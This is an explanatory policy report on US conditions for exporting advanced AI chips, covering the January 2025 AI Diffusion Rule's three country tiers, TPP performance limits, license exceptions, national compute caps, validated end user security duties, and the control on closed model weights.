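# Conditions on access to American AI chips: the 2025 Diffusion Rule, its withdrawal and the full-stack export program

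## What it means to attach conditions to AI chip exports

Advanced AI chips are processors that do the huge number of multiplications needed to train and run large AI models. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, and to a longer list of countries since 2023. Since 2025 it has tried several ways to decide who else abroad may have the best chips, and on what terms. The most ambitious was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It then made deals with single countries and set up a program to promote packages of American hardware, models and applications abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, removed most of the rule from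 the regulations, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Much of this policy rests on what this report calls conditioned access. A supplier that can withhold a good provides it only to buyers who accept stated obligations, checks whether they comply, and penalizes those who don't. Whether that works for AI chips depends a good deal on the chips' characteristics and on the alternatives available to buyers.

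### Why the United States can withhold chips

Know-how is hard to keep inside one country. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, little more than four months after o1 came out. Egan (2025) argued in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, that governments can control computing power far more easily than algorithms, because it is physical and comes from a narrow, specialized supply chain.

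A December 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of the debate over AI exports found that American firms design and own more of the world's high-end AI chips than firms from any other country. Allies such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control other key parts of the supply chain. China was the obvious alternative supplier, but low yields kept its factories from making enough advanced chips for its own use, so it had little reason to export them. Carnegie's analysts called the American advantage contingent and warned that forecasts of Chinese capability are very uncertain. Egan reports that China is putting close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a single state fund.

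### How export control works

Under the Export Administration Regulations, each controlled product has a classification number, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The number, destination, recipient and intended use determine whether an exporter needs a license for a given shipment. According to the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, an application for AI chips must include a purchase order, and BIS generally licenses no more than the quantity ordered. A license exception lets an exporter ship without applying if the shipment meets terms that BIS has set in advance. Under an exception that BIS created in 2023, exporters of certain chips just below the main performance limit notify the government instead of applying for a license.

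Exporters that need a license may still get one, depending on the policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) follows when it reviews applications. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, refusal is the expected outcome. Case-by-case review falls between the two. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. It set a presumption of approval for most buyers in the other countries where a license was required.

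For China, the result was close to a ban. Any chip above the limits needed a license that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was unlikely to grant, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Case-by-case review with conditions began only in January 2026, for some chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

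US export controls can apply to chips that never enter the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make them, and they can be shipped from there directly to a third country. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to certain items made abroad if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a plant that relies on American equipment. Advanced chipmaking uses American design software and machinery so widely that the rule covers almost any leading AI chip, whoever makes it. Buyers therefore can't avoid the controls by ordering directly from a foreign factory. BIS expanded the list of destinations for this rule in 2023, and its scope later became worldwide. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept that scope when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

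### Measuring a chip

To write a legal limit BIS needed a number for how powerful a chip is. It uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate computes A × B + C, and the industry counts it as two operations, hence the 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length puts 8-bit and 16-bit work on one scale. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts, and if it has several processing units, their results are added together.

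Take Nvidia's H100, a data center chip from 2022. NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the faster of its two versions, with an asterisk. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips weights that are zero, and BIS counts only "dense" work, without the shortcut. The dense rate is half as high, 1,979 trillion, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a computing vendor's guide. Data sheets already count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the 2 in the formula is in there already, and what remains is:

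1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits the dense rate is 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 is 15,824, which is the same result apart from rounding. One H100 therefore has a TPP of about 15,800.

In 2023, BIS set its main limit at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's 15,832. A lower limit of 1,600 applies to chips with high performance per square millimeter, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small, efficient chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts the H100 at almost ten times the control threshold, presumably because it uses the lower limit. The H100's figure is 9.9 times 1,600 but only 3.3 times 4,800.

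TPP can also be added up across many chips, so it can be used to set quotas. A thousand H100s have a total TPP of roughly 15.8 million. License applicants must state the total TPP of the chips they want to ship. Analysts often express this total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

### The bargain and the buyer's test

Conditional access has four parts: a good the supplier can withhold, an obligation on the buyer to do or stop doing something, a check on whether the buyer complies, and a penalty if it doesn't. With AI chips, the good includes the next generation of chips as well as the current one, because a data center that cannot renew its hardware soon falls behind. Checks can range from a written report to an inspector counting servers, and the penalty can be a fine or an end to deliveries.

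A buyer compares the offer with its outside option, meaning what it can get if it refuses. That might be Chinese chips, older chips that fall below the limits, or computing that it rents in another country. Write *V* for the value of access, *C* for the cost of the obligation and *O* for the value of the outside option. The buyer accepts if

*V* − *C* ≥ *O*

Suppose access to American chips is worth 100 to a company, complying with the conditions costs 20, and the best alternative is worth 60. The company accepts because it is left with 80, and the supplier could have set conditions that cost as much as 40. If the alternative improves to 85, the company turns down the original terms.

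The supplier sets *C* but has much less control over *O*, which its own conduct may even raise. This worry goes back to the start of the chip controls. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American suppliers. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and would keep them as focused as it could. People who favor wide exports cite commercial satellites, where US controls may have helped rival industries grow, though the Carnegie Endowment reports this only as a possibility. Carnegie also notes that Saudi Arabia, which had trouble buying American chips, was expanding joint ventures with Chinese companies. Egan writes that by 2025 even close allies were calling for computing that did not depend on the United States.

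*O* also depends on what the buyer wants to do. Running a finished model may take fewer cutting-edge chips than training a frontier model, so a Chinese offer could become good enough for everyday use well before it is good enough for training.

The test assumes the buyer believes the supplier's promise that compliance will bring chips and keep bringing them. The buyer pays to secure its data center at the start, but the chips arrive later, perhaps under another president. Suppose the company in the example sees only a three-in-four chance that the promise will be kept, and would lose its alternative before finding out. Access is then worth 75 to it, or 55 after the cost of compliance, so it takes the alternative at 60. The test also assumes the buyer believes the threat to punish violations. The supplier cannot easily get chips back after delivery, so a buyer that expects no one to check,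 or expects to be forgiven because it is a good customer, can sign the terms and ignore them.

### Security, safety and everything else

Discussions of "safeguards" on chip exports often group together obligations with different purposes. Security obligations protect against diversion and the theft of chips or model weights. Diversion is the passing of exported chips to a buyer or use that the rules forbid. Model weights are the numbers that hold what a trained model has learned, and whoever has them can run the model. Safety obligations concern how companies build, test and use their models. An example would be a duty to test, before release, whether a new model gives help with biological weapons. Commercial and political obligations include investing in the United States or dropping a Chinese supplier.

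An operator can meet every security obligation and still train a dangerous model for a customer nobody objects to. Security obligations are also easier for an outsider to check than obligations to test models. An inspector visiting a data center can see the guards, read the access logs and count the hardware, but would find it much harder to establish whether a developer tested a model properly, or tested it at all before using it internally.

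The Carnegie Endowment divides American thinking into three strategies: control, which would keep the technology within a small club of allies; diffusion, which would spread it quickly; and leverage, which would trade it for concessions. Supporters of leverage include people who want international AI safety and security standards and more traditional foreign policy hands who want influence over undecided states. Their demands compete because they draw on the same limited bargaining power. In the example above, that was 40, the gap between access and the alternative, and whatever the supplier uses to obtain investment pledges it cannot also use to obtain model testing. Commercial and political motives played a part in such arrangements even before 2025. People in industry defended Microsoft's agreement with the Emirati company G42, for example, partly as a way to keep Chinese firms from entrenching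 themselves.

### From denial to pre-approval, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment, in order to slow China's military modernization and surveillance. It set no standard of conduct that Chinese buyers could meet to get the chips. It also gave little notice. When companies later asked for longer lead times, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese users stock up on equipment and parts. That concern is reasonable, and it also applies to any later rule with a long compliance period.

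BIS revised the controls in October 2023, after receiving 43 public comments on the 2022 rule, and the changes took effect on November 17. The revision introduced the TPP limits described above and extended the license requirement from China and Macau to three country groups, including parts of the Middle East but excluding some close partners. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS also required a license to export controlled chips anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau. A Chinese company could therefore no longer avoid the rule by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in an unrestricted country. Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June 2026 that this requirement still applied after the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule.

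An important side effect of the 2023 revision was that BIS gained bargaining power over countries outside the embargoed group. It could now withhold chips from buyers it was willing in principle to supply, so it could ask for something in return for access.

BIS first made a standing offer in October 2024, when it opened a validated end user (VEU) program for data centers in any country where AI chips needed a license, except the embargoed ones. A VEU is a company that BIS approves in advance to receive controlled items without a license for each shipment. BIS already ran such a program for China and India. Under the new version, a data center operator would meet strict requirements once, and American exporters could then ship to it under a general authorization.

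BIS's requirements in return were almost entirely about security. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), applicants had to disclose their current and potential customers, any dealings with organizations on US restricted lists, their physical and cyber defenses, their rules on staff access and their plan for keeping out prohibited suppliers. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed the application and considered whether the host government had given its own assurances. The approval letter could add conditions, such as barring access by people working for entities of concern or capping the computing power those entities could rent.

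Approved operators had to report to BIS twice a year on their chip inventory, their customers and what the customers were using the computing power for, and had to admit American officials for on-site reviews. BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an operator's approval. BIS justified the program partly by the danger that advanced models could make cyberweapons or biological weapons easier to develop, but it did not ask for any model testing. The reporting on use and a bar on end uses that the export regulations already restricted, such as weapons work, were the closest the program came to a safety obligation.

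BIS expected about ten applications. A company that applied and failed lost little, because it could still seek ordinary licenses. Since that alternative was open to everyone, the program was worth joining mainly for operators who bought chips often enough for speed to matter. The conditions also lapsed for any chips that stopped needing a license, so if Washington later relaxed the underlying control, they would no longer apply to chips already exported.

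## The January 2025 rule: three groups of countries and their chip limits

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), three months after opening its data center program. The framework was an interim final rule, a regulation that takes legal effect before the agency has considered public comments. It extended the license requirement for advanced AI chips, which had applied only to certain destinations and parent companies, to the whole world. It also created exceptions that were generous for companies from 18 partner countries and much tighter for companies from most others. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply.

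### What the government wanted

The government had two aims that are hard to combine: to keep the computing power for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries, and to have everyone else keep buying American technology. The White House spoke of ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails". National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan stated both aims in one sentence of the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

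BIS reasoned that every export of advanced chips or models carries some risk of theft or diversion, even to a trusted company in an allied country. It also thought that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that American developers might need large data centers abroad to stay ahead. So it regulated where big clusters of chips and copies of model weights are kept, but did not restrict the use of models over the internet. A hospital in Kenya, for example, could still query an American model through an app.

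BIS also made a safety argument, writing that if the largest clusters and the most advanced weights spread in stages, people would have time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards. The chip limits themselves did not require anyone to do that work.

The administration also had a practical motive, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). After 2023, buyers in the United Arab Emirates and some other countries needed a license for each purchase. The Emirati company G42 got its chips only after months of talks, during which it gave up its holdings in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment. Officials liked the outcome but looked for standard terms to avoid repeating the process country by country.

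To justify requiring a license even for exports to Canada or Japan, BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was needed. A worldwide requirement would let BIS see where the chips were and who had them, and attach conditions even in friendly countries. The requirement used the TPP limits that BIS had set in 2023, and chips somewhat below them stayed under the older rules. BIS also extended an existing exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming computers, to every country outside the embargoed group.

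### The three tiers

Analysts soon called the three groups "tiers". Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS gave two criteria for the list. A country's government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

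A company located in one of these countries counted as Tier 1 only if its headquarters and those of its ultimate parent were also in the group. The German subsidiary of an Indian company, for example, did not qualify.

Tier 3 was Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries, plus Macau. Its members included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and BIS kept its presumption of denial for all of them. Two law firms' membership lists agree on 21 countries besides Macau but differ on the rest. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) also lists Burma and Cyprus, while Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists Nicaragua instead.

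Every other country was in Tier 2, which put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen. The Carnegie Endowment counted "almost two dozen" NATO members in Tier 2, but the list shows 19 of the alliance's 32, including Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal and Greece. Only ten of the European Union's 27 member states were in Tier 1.

BIS did not explain its decision on any single country, so the available explanations are outsiders' interpretations. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggests that even loyal allies faced an unofficial second test of whether they had the staff, legal powers and will to police re-exports as strictly as the United States does. CSIS says officials had flagged Eastern European and Southeast Asian partners as diversion risks. It attributes India's placement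 to its history of nonalignment and Switzerland's to its neutrality, and notes that Saudi Arabia and the UAE are outside Western intelligence-sharing.

Gibson Dunn gives a simpler explanation, that the US government believed none of the Tier 2 countries had yet adopted the kind of controls on AI chips and computing power that Tier 1 countries had introduced in recent years. This fits the first of BIS's two criteria, and it could cover Israel and Singapore, for which CSIS gives no specific reason. Which explanation is right matters to a government that wants to join Tier 1, because it can pass new export controls in a year or two, but a reputation for weak enforcement takes longer to lose, and Switzerland is unlikely to give up its neutrality to get more chips. BIS described in some detail how a Tier 2 country could get a larger limit, but not how one could join Tier 1.

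Tier 2 eased the rules for some countries and tightened them for others, which helps explain why governments reacted so differently. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a license for any controlled chip since 2023, and CSIS points out that they could now get small quantities without one. Polish buyers had needed no license before but now faced a national limit.

### Routes for buyers without trusted status

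Companies could apply for validated end user status, which let them receive far more chips in return for taking on security duties. The status had a universal version for Tier 1 companies and a national version for others. Buyers without it had four main ways to get chips.

The first was License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), which let companies both located and headquartered in Tier 1 buy any quantity of chips without a license. Before the first shipment, the company that would own the chips had to sign a certificate promising not to pass them to a company from outside Tier 1, supply forbidden users or uses, or rent the chips to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. Most Tier 1 buyers could therefore meet the new worldwide requirement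 by signing a certificate that the seller kept on file.

Three days later, on January 16, BIS narrowed this exception with a companion rule. For the main categories of chips, the rule limited the exception to products from "approved" or "authorized" designers, according to Perkins Coie. BIS worried about contract factories, which make chips to a customer's design and rely on the customer to classify them correctly. A dishonest customer could order a controlled chip and describe it as a weaker one.

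License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) was for small orders. Any buyer outside Tier 3 without a parent there could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,699 H100s

The allowance covered purchases from all sellers together. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), assigns it to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not claim a separate allowance for each subsidiary. The chips had to go directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. The buyer had to certify that it was still under its limit, and the seller had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days. The seller also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

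According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough for this exception, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations. These chips did not count against the national limit. Thirty unrelated companies in one country could together have bought about 51,000 H100s a year, more than the country's three-year limit. BIS evidently cared less about the number of chips in a country than about large clusters under one owner, since training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together. But one owner might secretly control all thirty companies, and the main safeguard against that was the buyer's own certificate.

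License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) let private companies outside Tier 3 receive chips for development, production or storage without a license, provided the finished products were not bound for Tier 3 customers. Chips cross borders several times in the supply chain before anyone uses them, for instance on the way to a server plant, and without an exception each crossing could have required a license. Companies using ACM could not train a model on the chips. They had to keep records of the chips entering and leaving each facility and update them at least every six months. BIS excluded companies controlled by a foreign government, and the companion rule's restriction to approved designers also applied.

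Anyone else needed an ordinary license. BIS would presume approval for buyers located or headquartered in Tier 1, which helped companies that AIA left out, such as the German subsidiary of the Indian group. For a Tier 2 company buying chips for use at home, BIS would presume approval up to the country's limit and apply a "policy of denial" above it. That is stricter than a presumption of denial because the company cannot argue that its case deserves an exception.

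Licenses for these chips would generally expire after one year, whereas most export licenses last four. The shorter term and the requirement to submit a purchase order would make it harder for a company to claim part of a national limit before it had a use for the chips.

### The limit in chips

Each Tier 2 country had the same limit, 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, whatever its size. At 15,832 per H100, that is:

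790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The cap applied to the total a country could have installed over the whole period, so a country that used it up in 2025 could not count on a new allowance in 2026. CSIS concludes that such a country could import nothing more until after 2027. This slightly overstates the restriction, because trusted companies and small buyers had separate allowances, and BIS said that chips that broke, were lost or left the country would stop counting toward the cap. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count.

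The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to publish a running total for each country. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explained that any computing power BIS licensed for a company without trusted status would count against the host country's limit. Its example makes no exception for companies from other countries, so on that wording, an American firm that built a data center in Chile under an ordinary license would have used up part of Chile's allowance.

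A government could as much as double its limit, to 1.58 billion TPP (about 99,800 H100s), by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The White House described broader terms, under which the country would align its export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. A company could start this process by requesting more than the limit in its license application and naming the officials in its government whom BIS should contact.

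The regulations had a list for countries that had given such assurances. BIS published it blank, and it was still blank in late July 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025). By then the US government had said it would not enforce the rule, so the blank list is weak evidence of how many governments would have accepted the offer.

Fifty thousand H100s would have cost roughly $1.25 billion by CSIS's estimate. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of the older and slower A100 chips, so the limit was hardly trivial when BIS wrote it. But Nvidia was about to replace the H100. CSIS, using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, worked out that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 of the newer B200s or 13,200 GB300s. That implies a TPP of about 36,000 for a B200 and 60,000 for a GB300, and at those rates the main allowances come to:

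| Allowance | TPP | H100s | B200s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small buyer, per year (LPP) | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 | 450 |
| One Tier 2 country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 | 13,200 |
| The same country with a doubled limit | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 43,900 | 26,300 |

The limit allows the same amount of computing power in every column, and 13,200 GB300s are no worse for the buyer than 50,000 H100s. CSIS presents this as a shrinking limit, but only the country's position relative to everyone else shrinks. CSIS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years. It calculates that by 2027 the limit would equal only about 6,400 of that year's chips, while companies in Tier 1 could buy as many of those as they liked.

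BIS expected the AI frontier to advance, so it let the limits for trusted companies rise. A single company with national trusted status could have eight times as much computing power in 2027 as in the first quarter of 2025. The country limit stayed flat, and BIS wrote that this limit was partly meant to encourage companies to qualify for trusted status. In the buyer's test, the flat limit was the outside option that BIS controlled, and BIS had arranged for it to lose value every year.

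The national limit would hardly have mattered to most Tier 2 countries. The Carnegie Endowment judged that the rule mainly affected the few countries with both the ambition and the ability to build large AI data centers. Malaysia was one of them. CSIS expected its data center capacity to reach about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, with nearly half of that suited to the newest Nvidia chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 50,000 allowed under the national limit would need about 35 megawatts, or perhaps twice that with servers and cooling. That is only a few percent of the expected capacity. The rest would have had to go to trusted companies or to other kinds of computing.

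### One buyer, three orders

Suppose a Polish company without trusted status wants to build a data center in Poland and orders 1,000 H100s. Their total TPP is 15.8 million, within the 26.9 million that LPP allows each year. The company signs a certificate and buys directly from the exporter, who notifies BIS before shipping. Neither needs a license. The order doesn't count toward Poland's limit, and the company can buy another 699 H100s under LPP in the same year.

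If the company now wants 20,000 chips, the order comes to 317 million TPP, nearly twelve times the small-order allowance, so the exporter applies for a license and attaches the purchase order. BIS presumes approval if enough of Poland's limit is left, and this order uses 40 percent of it. A second company could buy the same number, but a third could not, even if it had better security than the first two. Below the limit, BIS was in effect rationing chips in the order that companies applied, so they had good reason to apply early.

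An order for 80,000 chips comes to 1.27 billion TPP, 60 percent more than Poland's entire limit. BIS would refuse it even if nobody else in the country had bought a chip. If the Polish government secured the full doubling of its limit, the order would fit but use four-fifths of the new limit.

The company could also apply for national trusted status. Its chips would then no longer count against Poland's limit, but it would have its own ceiling, which rose each quarter. In the third quarter of 2025 this ceiling was 1.266 billion TPP, or 79,964 H100s, 36 fewer than it needed. The company could get the remaining 36 chips in the fourth quarter, when the ceiling rose to almost 100,000 H100s.

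The Polish company could also have rented computing power, since BIS did not stop Tier 2 companies from using chips owned by others to run finished models or train ordinary ones. An American cloud company with trusted status could have built the data center in Poland and rented it to the same customer without using any of Poland's limit. The American company would have kept control of the hardware. The Carnegie Endowment says officials intended this arrangement, with American cloud providers as the gatekeepers.

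### The control on model weights

BIS also required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning models whose weights the developer has not published. Anyone who copies these weights has the trained model without needing the chips to train it. BIS created a new classification, 4E091, for models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.

BIS took the number of training operations as a rough measure of capability, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. Its technical note shows how to count them, using a simple network with *N* learned parameters as the example. Each item of training data takes about 2*N* operations on the way forward through the network and 4*N* on the way back, when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. With *D* items of data, the total is:

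operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

AI researchers use the same formula as a rule of thumb for language models. Each item of data is a token, roughly a short word or part of one. A model with one trillion parameters reaches 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

BIS also tried to prevent developers from undercounting training operations. Developers often train one model on text written by another, which transfers some of the first model's ability to the new one with little computation. If more than a tenth of the training operations involved unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train that model.

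The Carnegie Endowment wrote in January 2025 that no existing model met the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Perkins Coie put the threshold at about twice the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, and CSIS put it at ten times that used for the GPT-4 generation. But a Tier 2 country could plausibly reach it with the chips BIS allowed it to buy. If 50,000 H100s ran at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit rate of 989 trillion operations per second, a plausible share for a large training run, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. BIS said the national limits would let Tier 2 users develop any model "short of the frontier". That would hold only if several owners shared a country's chips or the frontier moved well past 10²⁶ operations.

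The limits on weights, like those on chips, depended heavily on the company's home country. A company based in Tier 1 could use exception AIA to keep controlled weights in any country outside Tier 3, as long as the facility met BIS's security standards. Companies based elsewhere needed a license, and their applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS justified this strictness by noting that after a single theft, weights can be copied and sent anywhere. But it let Tier 1 companies share weights with their permanent employees of foreign nationality, which would otherwise have counted as an export.

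The rule required no license for models with published weights, however large. Users could also train a published model further and keep the result private, as long as the extra training stayed below 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. BIS judged that the benefits of open weights, for instance to small companies and safety researchers, outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of no open model that had passed 10²⁶ operations. It also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one, since no one would have reason to steal them. The threshold for controlling closed models would therefore have risen as open models improved.

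CSIS saw an unintended incentive in the rule. A Tier 2 developer with a controlled model could escape the control by publishing the weights, and Tier 2 countries in general would have a reason to build on open models, of which China was becoming the leading supplier. If the goal is a world that runs on American technology, this incentive works against it.

BIS extended its controls to models trained abroad by adapting the foreign direct product rule, which it already used for chips made in foreign factories. It treated a data center as a plant, the controlled chips inside as major components of that plant, and the weights as its product. If a company in Singapore had trained a closed model above the threshold on H100s, the weights would have come under American law even if no American had worked on them. The company could have sold access to the model over the internet, but it would have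 needed a BIS license to put a copy on a server in Indonesia, and BIS would presumably have refused.

Since nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology, Gibson Dunn concluded that few closed models of this size anywhere would have escaped the rule. The firm was less sure that BIS could enforce it. It thought BIS had been writing such rules faster than it could apply them abroad, and that it was unclear how foreign developers would learn of BIS's claim over their models or whether they would accept it. BIS did have leverage over the companies that rent out computing power. It warned them that they might be liable for aiding a violation if they helped a customer from outside Tier 1 train a controlled model and the customer then took the weights abroad without a license.

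## Trusted-company status and the security duties it required

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company that wanted more chips than the small-order exception and the country limits allowed could apply to become a validated end user (VEU). It would get a much larger allowance of its own in return for following the terms in the 19 paragraphs of supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created this arrangement by dividing its October 2024 VEU program for data centers into a universal status (UVEU) and a national one (NVEU).

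Universal status was for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Tier 1. A single approval let them build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3. National status covered one named country, so a company that wanted to build in two countries had to apply twice. Companies from Tier 2 could apply only for national status. Companies from Tier 1 could apply for either, and national status might have suited some of them better.

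### The application

In the earlier example, a Polish company wants 80,000 H100s for a data center in Poland. Data centers often involve several firms, and one may own the building while others guard it or run the servers. The owner of the chips has to apply for national status, and if a different firm operates them, that firm needs national status too. If the landlord provides the guards, the Polish company has to name the landlord and get written assurances from it.

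The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires a company seeking trusted status to list its subsidiaries and joint ventures, give the address of each site, and explain why it needs each controlled item and how much computing power each intended use requires. Someone with authority to bind the company must also sign a statement that it will follow the rules.

In January 2025 BIS changed its questions, widening the gap between the two kinds of applicant. It stopped asking applicants for universal status to list their customers, but still asked applicants for national status to do so. It also asked national applicants how they would verify that the chips had stayed in the approved country, and suggested measuring ping times to nearby secure servers. A ping is a short message that a computer answers at once. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per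 millisecond, so if the round trip to a server in Warsaw takes four milliseconds, the chips are at most 400 kilometers away. This helps narrow down their location but doesn't prove they are in Poland, because a circle of that radius around Warsaw includes part of Belarus, which is in Tier 3.

A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, chaired by Commerce, then decides on the application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote for approval but only a majority to withdraw it. The committee has 30 days from when all the departments receive the complete application, but this period pauses whenever it asks for more information. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a higher committee. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*,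 the officials consider the applicant's record on export controls, its relationships with other companies, and the quality of the host country's export controls.

BIS promised applicants for universal status that it would grant the original application without adding conditions to those in supplement no. 10. It made no such promise to applicants for national status, who might face further requirements depending on the risks of their location. Their eligibility also depended on their governments, though the rule is inconsistent about how strictly. One passage says that the United States "may" seek assurances from the host government first, while supplement no. 10 makes companies outside Tier 1 eligible only if their government has an arrangement with Washington. CSIS wrote that applicants were "strongly encouraged" to secure such an assurance. Under the stricter wording, the Polish company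 could meet every other requirement and still fail because the two governments had no arrangement.

After approval, BIS would add the company to a list in the regulations so that exporters could see where they could ship without a license. The company could have its corporate address listed instead of the data center's, and then show exporters its approval letter to prove the data center's location. By January 29, 2025, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025) had given exporters codes for declaring shipments to both kinds of trusted company.

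A company with universal status did not have to apply again for each new data center. It had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to the site and 60 days before moving chips from one country to another.

If a company broke the rules, BIS could revoke its status in one country or worldwide, refuse it further chips and pursue ordinary legal penalties. If the US or the host country canceled the arrangement between their governments, BIS could also revoke the national status of companies covered by it, even if they had followed the rules, and could stop companies with universal status from operating in that country.

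### The location limits for universal status

Universal status limited the share of its computing power that a company could keep abroad. BIS calculated the total by adding up the TPP of all controlled chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. The company could keep no more than 25 percent of that total outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside Tier 1. A company headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of its total there.

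For an American company with the equivalent of one million H100s, this means:

- at least 500,000 in the United States
- at most 250,000 in all Tier 2 countries together
- at most 70,000 in any one Tier 2 country

To use its full Tier 2 share, the company would have had to build in at least four countries. A French company of the same size would have had to meet only the last two limits, and could have kept 750,000 in France and none in the United States.

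Because the limits were percentages, the number of chips they allowed rose as a company grew. A company at the 7 percent limit in Malaysia would have needed to add about 13 chips in other countries for each one it added there. The limits were not very demanding for the industry as a whole, because more than half of AI data center capacity was already in the United States and more than three-quarters was in Tier 1, according to CSIS, citing SemiAnalysis. But companies differed widely in how close they were to the limits. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably take it over the 7 percent limit unless it expanded aggressively in Tier 1.

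### The ceilings for national status

A company with national status had a fixed ceiling in each country where BIS had approved it. BIS published the ceilings in TPP for each quarter through 2027. Converted at 15,832 per H100 and about 60,000 per GB300, they come to:

| Date | TPP | H100s | GB300s | Multiple of the country limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 10,600 | 0.8 |
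| End of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 26,400 | 2.0 |
| End of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | 71,200 | 5.4 |
| All of 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 84,400 | 6.4 |

These figures are cumulative limits on what a company could install, so the 270,000 at the end of 2026 includes the 100,000 from the year before. BIS estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models, then set the limits about 12 months behind that estimate.

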